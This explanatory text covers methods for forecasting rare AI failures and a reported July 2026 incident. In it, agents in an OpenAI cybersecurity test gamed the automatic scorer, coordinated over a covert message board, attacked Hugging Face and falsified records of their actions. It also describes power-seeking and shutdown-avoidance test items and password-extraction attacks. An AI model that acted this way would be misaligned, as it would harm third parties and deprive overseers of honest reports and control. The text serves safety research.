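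For example, suppose that in a test set of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. The table extends the line through these two points. (The real method uses ten points.)

| One query in | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.91 | 0.00000001 |
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 100,000 | −2.05 | 0.0004 |
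| 1 billion | −0.90 | 0.09 |

Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would almost certainly not have produced the behavior. But the line predicts that the worst of a billion queries would produce it about 9% of the time.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides the reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, one of the three, the tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues argue for this family by analogy with how regularly a language model's prediction error falls during training. That analogy is only suggestive, so the evidence for the line has to come from the accuracy of its predictions.

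### How accurate the forecasts were

In one study, researchers generated 100,000 queries designed to extract harmful information on each of 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals or biological agents. They used a small part of the queries to forecast how models would behave on a much larger part. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

When misuse forecasts used 900 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of query counts tested, some with only 100 test queries, the share was 72%.

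The baseline method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 2 means being off by a factor of 100.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
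| Chance of at least one failure in one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline does badly because the bulk of the scores gives little information about the extremes. It underestimated the highest elicitation probability in 72% of cases, whereas the straight line did so in 34%. An unbiased method would underestimate about half the time, so the straight line tends to overestimate. That is the safer error, because underestimates give a developer false confidence.

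The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. In absolute terms, the average errors were below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny.

The bottom row of the table matters most for a widely used model. If the elicitation probabilities of the queries are $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and the model answers each query once, the chance of at least one failure is

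$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues found cases in their data where this chance was high even though no single query was likely to cause a failure.

Most of these experiments counted only one exact sentence as a failure. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers to 10,000 queries, at least 100 times per query, and counted any answer containing a key term for the dangerous task as a failure. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude. They correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed one half in 75% of cases.

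They also studied behavior that no user was trying to provoke. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are instructions that set a model up as, say, a sales or health assistant. They then asked the model to choose between two actions, one of which would gain it power or let it avoid shutdown. When no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than the good one, the forecast of the bad choice's highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the baseline. These were artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may differ from what it would do in a long task.

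The longest forecasts in these experiments covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test set. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would cover a million times as many. Jones and colleagues think the method would still work, but they couldn't check it at that scale.

### When the test set lacks a rare kind of request

Extrapolating a straight line from the highest test scores gives poor forecasts if the worst requests in use are of a kind missing from the test set. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million prompts and makes a model likely to comply when it should refuse. A test set of a million prompts has only a 1% chance of containing such a prompt, while ten billion prompts in use would include about a hundred.

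They proved that for large test sets, the forecast of the highest score minus the actual highest score is approximately

$$T + C - G.$$

$T$ is sampling noise, and its distribution is the same for every model apart from a scale factor. With ten test scores and the usual way of estimating how rare each one is, $T$ is positive on average, which may be why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues tended to be too high. $C$ comes from the curvature of the tail. If the scores rise faster than a straight line, $C$ is negative and the forecast is too low, and if they rise more slowly, the forecast is too high.

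$G$ is the error from a kind of input missing from the test set, and it is never negative. When the test set contains only common kinds of request, the line describes only those, and the forecast is too low by the amount the rare kind rises above the line. A planted trigger is an extreme case, because ordinary requests never contain it. Measuring the common requests more precisely doesn't reduce $G$. If scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common inputs can do well.

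The theory assumes that the tail's curvature becomes negligible as the test set grows. This assumption fails for very heavy tails, and the formula then leaves out an error about as large as the noise.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. They chose prompts marked as toxic and used the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest score for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example with the smallest Qwen3 model, it was too low by a factor of about 60. (They picked this example to illustrate a large error.)

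All eleven underestimates seem to conflict with the 34% that Jones and colleagues found. One likely reason is that they generated all the queries on a topic from the same instructions. Their queries were therefore much more alike than messages from real users, which would make it easier for a small test set to represent the rest. An offensive opening word is also a much milder failure than instructions for a weapon, and tails may differ between behaviors.

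### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that the straight line fits it better. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that stands in for actual use. They use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

A model could become more predictable by becoming worse. In training on one fixed split without a safeguard against this, the squared forecast error on new inputs fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore lets a score influence training only when the change would lower that score.

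Researchers tried this in two artificial settings. In a password game, a language model has to keep a secret while prompts try to extract it. Highly effective prompts, optimized by a computer search, made up 0.32% of the inputs. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. In the other setting, a program navigates grid layouts, about 0.15% of which are full of traps. The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs.

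| Method | Password game | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the forecast, leaving the model unchanged | Below 6 | 6 |
| Training to reduce risk directly | Below 6 | 15 |
| Training to reduce risk, then correcting the forecast | Below 6 | 26 |
| Training for predictable failure | About 60 | 14 |
| Training for predictable failure, then correcting the forecast | About 75 | 52 |

A 60-fold reduction in squared error makes a typical error about eight times smaller. The training also reduced risk. In the password game, it lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, similar to the drop from reducing risk directly.

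Since training used only the first word of each answer, the model might have learned to leak the password later in the answer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer answers from a 4-billion-parameter model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 where the leak came after the first word, and in none after training.

Results on the toxic WildChat prompts were weaker. Early runs there ruined the model's ordinary replies. A version designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal and reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 3.2, so a typical error shrank by a little less than half. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 groups of new prompts.

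The main weakness of this approach is that the training inputs have to include the rare kind of failure. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new passwords and new layouts, but only of the kinds the models had trained on. A developer who has never thought of a kind of request, or has no examples of it, can't use this training to make the model's failures on it predictable.

### Searching for the failure

Another way to estimate a rare failure is to look for inputs that cause it and then correct for having looked. If $D(x)$ is the normal probability of an input and $Q(x)$ its probability under the search, then

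$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{failure on } x\}\right],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the model fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. If the search makes a certain bad input a million times as common, each failure on it counts as one millionth of a failure. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs on transformers with one, two and four layers. The "failure" was the model giving a particular word as its top prediction. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input to find the true probabilities, then chose words with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

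Importance sampling did best, followed by a method that extrapolates from the model's internal activations. This method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and recombines parts from different inputs, so 1,000 inputs yield a million artificial activations. Fitting a bell curve to the gap between the target word's score and the highest score was barely better than always guessing the same probability.

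Importance sampling did better than extrapolating from activations in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but it fails if the search never finds a bad input. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output. Yet one can easily estimate how often that output occurs by treating the outputs as random. This is why they remain interested in extrapolating from activations.

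*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found problems with both approaches. For the rarest words, importance sampling often found no input that produced the word and returned an estimate of zero. The activation method tended to overestimate because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they need not be. The original comparison had also adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

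Their own estimator breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If an activation has a one-in-ten chance of reaching each of nine successive levels, given that it reached the previous one, the chance of reaching all nine is one in a billion. The estimator needs only enough samples to measure one-in-ten chances. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it beat the older activation method in the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the older method could win because it tended to overestimate.

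All this work uses very small models, single-word outputs and artificial text. A harmful plan that an AI system carries out over many steps is much harder to define precisely, and even harder to find by search.

### What the forecasts share with benign overfitting theory

The table compares these methods with the strongest theoretical guarantee for rare errors, the exponential bound for linear rules with light-tailed inputs.

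| | Exponential bound for linear rules | Clean tests (3/N) | Line through the highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs | From the training distribution | Independent draws from the test distribution | Independent draws from the test distribution |
| Form of the model | Linear, as is the true function | Any | Any, given a score for how close it is to failing |
| Basis for the claim about rare failures | Average error and the assumed tails of the inputs | The number of tests | The ten highest scores |
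| Additional assumption | None | None | The line continues beyond the test data |

Benign overfitting theory and forecasting both assume independent draws from a single distribution, but forecasting needs no linear model, covariance matrix or effective rank. It measures the upper end of the tail in the trained model instead of deriving the tail from assumptions about the inputs. The calculation doesn't depend on whether the model fitted its training labels exactly.

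The shared assumption is a serious weakness for both. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be almost identical by two standard measures, yet their highest scores can be arbitrarily far apart over enough uses. This can happen because a tiny change in the frequency of rare inputs hardly affects the distribution as a whole. When they drew the password game's test prompts only from the mildest family and the prompts in use from the others, the untrained model's squared forecast error rose from about 3 to 14. Training on similarly mismatched sets restored most of the accuracy, but that requires samples from the distribution in use.

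Users can also create the mismatch deliberately. Jones and colleagues used queries from a fixed procedure that didn't depend on the model's answers, but a real attacker can notice which attempts almost work and try more like them.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, language models that carry out tasks in many steps, on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. About 700 of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the events for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files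 that the agents exchanged.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but some noticed traces of one another in a shared store of software packages. They had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat. One of them turned the store into a message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually used. The agents divided up the work of fooling the automatic scorer and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

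These failures were far from independent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined it, though the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents launched. The agents ran on only a few models and many had impossible tasks, so they might have behaved alike to some extent without any contact. But they also influenced one another. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some volunteered for experiments whose results would help the group, even though taking part would probably make them fail their own tasks.

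Dependence between agents can make mass failures far more likely without changing the average failure rate. If each of 1,000 agents has a one-in-a-million chance of joining an attack, the expected number of attackers is 0.001. If the agents decide independently, the chance that 700 of them join is less than $10^{-3{,}900}$. If they join only in groups of 700, that chance is about one in 700,000. The expected number of attackers is the same in both cases, so a bound on the average failure rate can't distinguish them.

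Testing agents one at a time would also have missed this behavior, since an isolated agent has no message board to find. Testing 1,200 agents that share one board would be closer to a single test of the group than to 1,200 independent tests, and the 3/N bound is uninformative when $N$ is 1.

### Turning incidents into a rate

An incident like this shows that a failure can happen, and a good investigation can show how. Estimating a rate also requires knowing how many comparable occasions passed without a failure, and here it isn't clear what to count as an occasion. The attack rate was at most a few percent among agents launched, but over 90% among agents already on the board. If we count experiments of this kind instead, there was one attack in an unknown number of experiments.

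Wijk and colleagues didn't address whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, which was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. They mention that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. The news site The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log incidents systematically. Dozens of incidents are strong evidence that such behavior isn't a fluke, but we can't calculate its frequency without knowing how many similar runs went well.

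Even when the number of runs is known, a single failure gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. If one failure occurs in $N$ independent and comparable runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about $0.025/N$ to $5.6/N$, so the upper bound is more than 200 times the lower bound.

Missed failures make the estimate worse. If monitoring detects only a share $d$ of failures, then $N$ uses with no recorded failure imply

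$$p \le \frac{3}{dN}.$$

If no failures are detected in a million uses, but the detection rate is only 1%, there could be 300,000 failures in a billion uses instead of 3,000. The detection rate is also hard to measure when a system tries to hide what it did. At least 96 of the transcripts in the Hugging Face investigation contained falsified records of the agents' actions. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and the agents apparently wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But the investigators had to rely on AI models to search the enormous transcripts, and they know these searches missed some falsifications.

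### A low risk estimate that depends on weak capabilities

Companies also publish assessments of how likely their models are to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely in its models, and that the expected harm from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low. It draws on experience with earlier models, training processes designed to produce misalignment, and tests of the current models. Anthropic acknowledges that context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected, and that models might recognize that they are being tested more often than it believes.

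Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they did not think the report's evidence was good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

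An estimate that depends on limited capabilities provides little information about how often a model tries to do something harmful. The chance of a catastrophe from a given use is

$$P(\text{serious attempt}) \times P(\text{success, given an attempt}).$$

If the chance that an attempt causes a catastrophe rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, the risk becomes a hundred times as large, even if attempts are no more frequent. A clean record from weaker models would not show this increase, because their attempts would rarely have caused one.

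Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, describes this as a problem for the whole field in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra thinks it is difficult to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.
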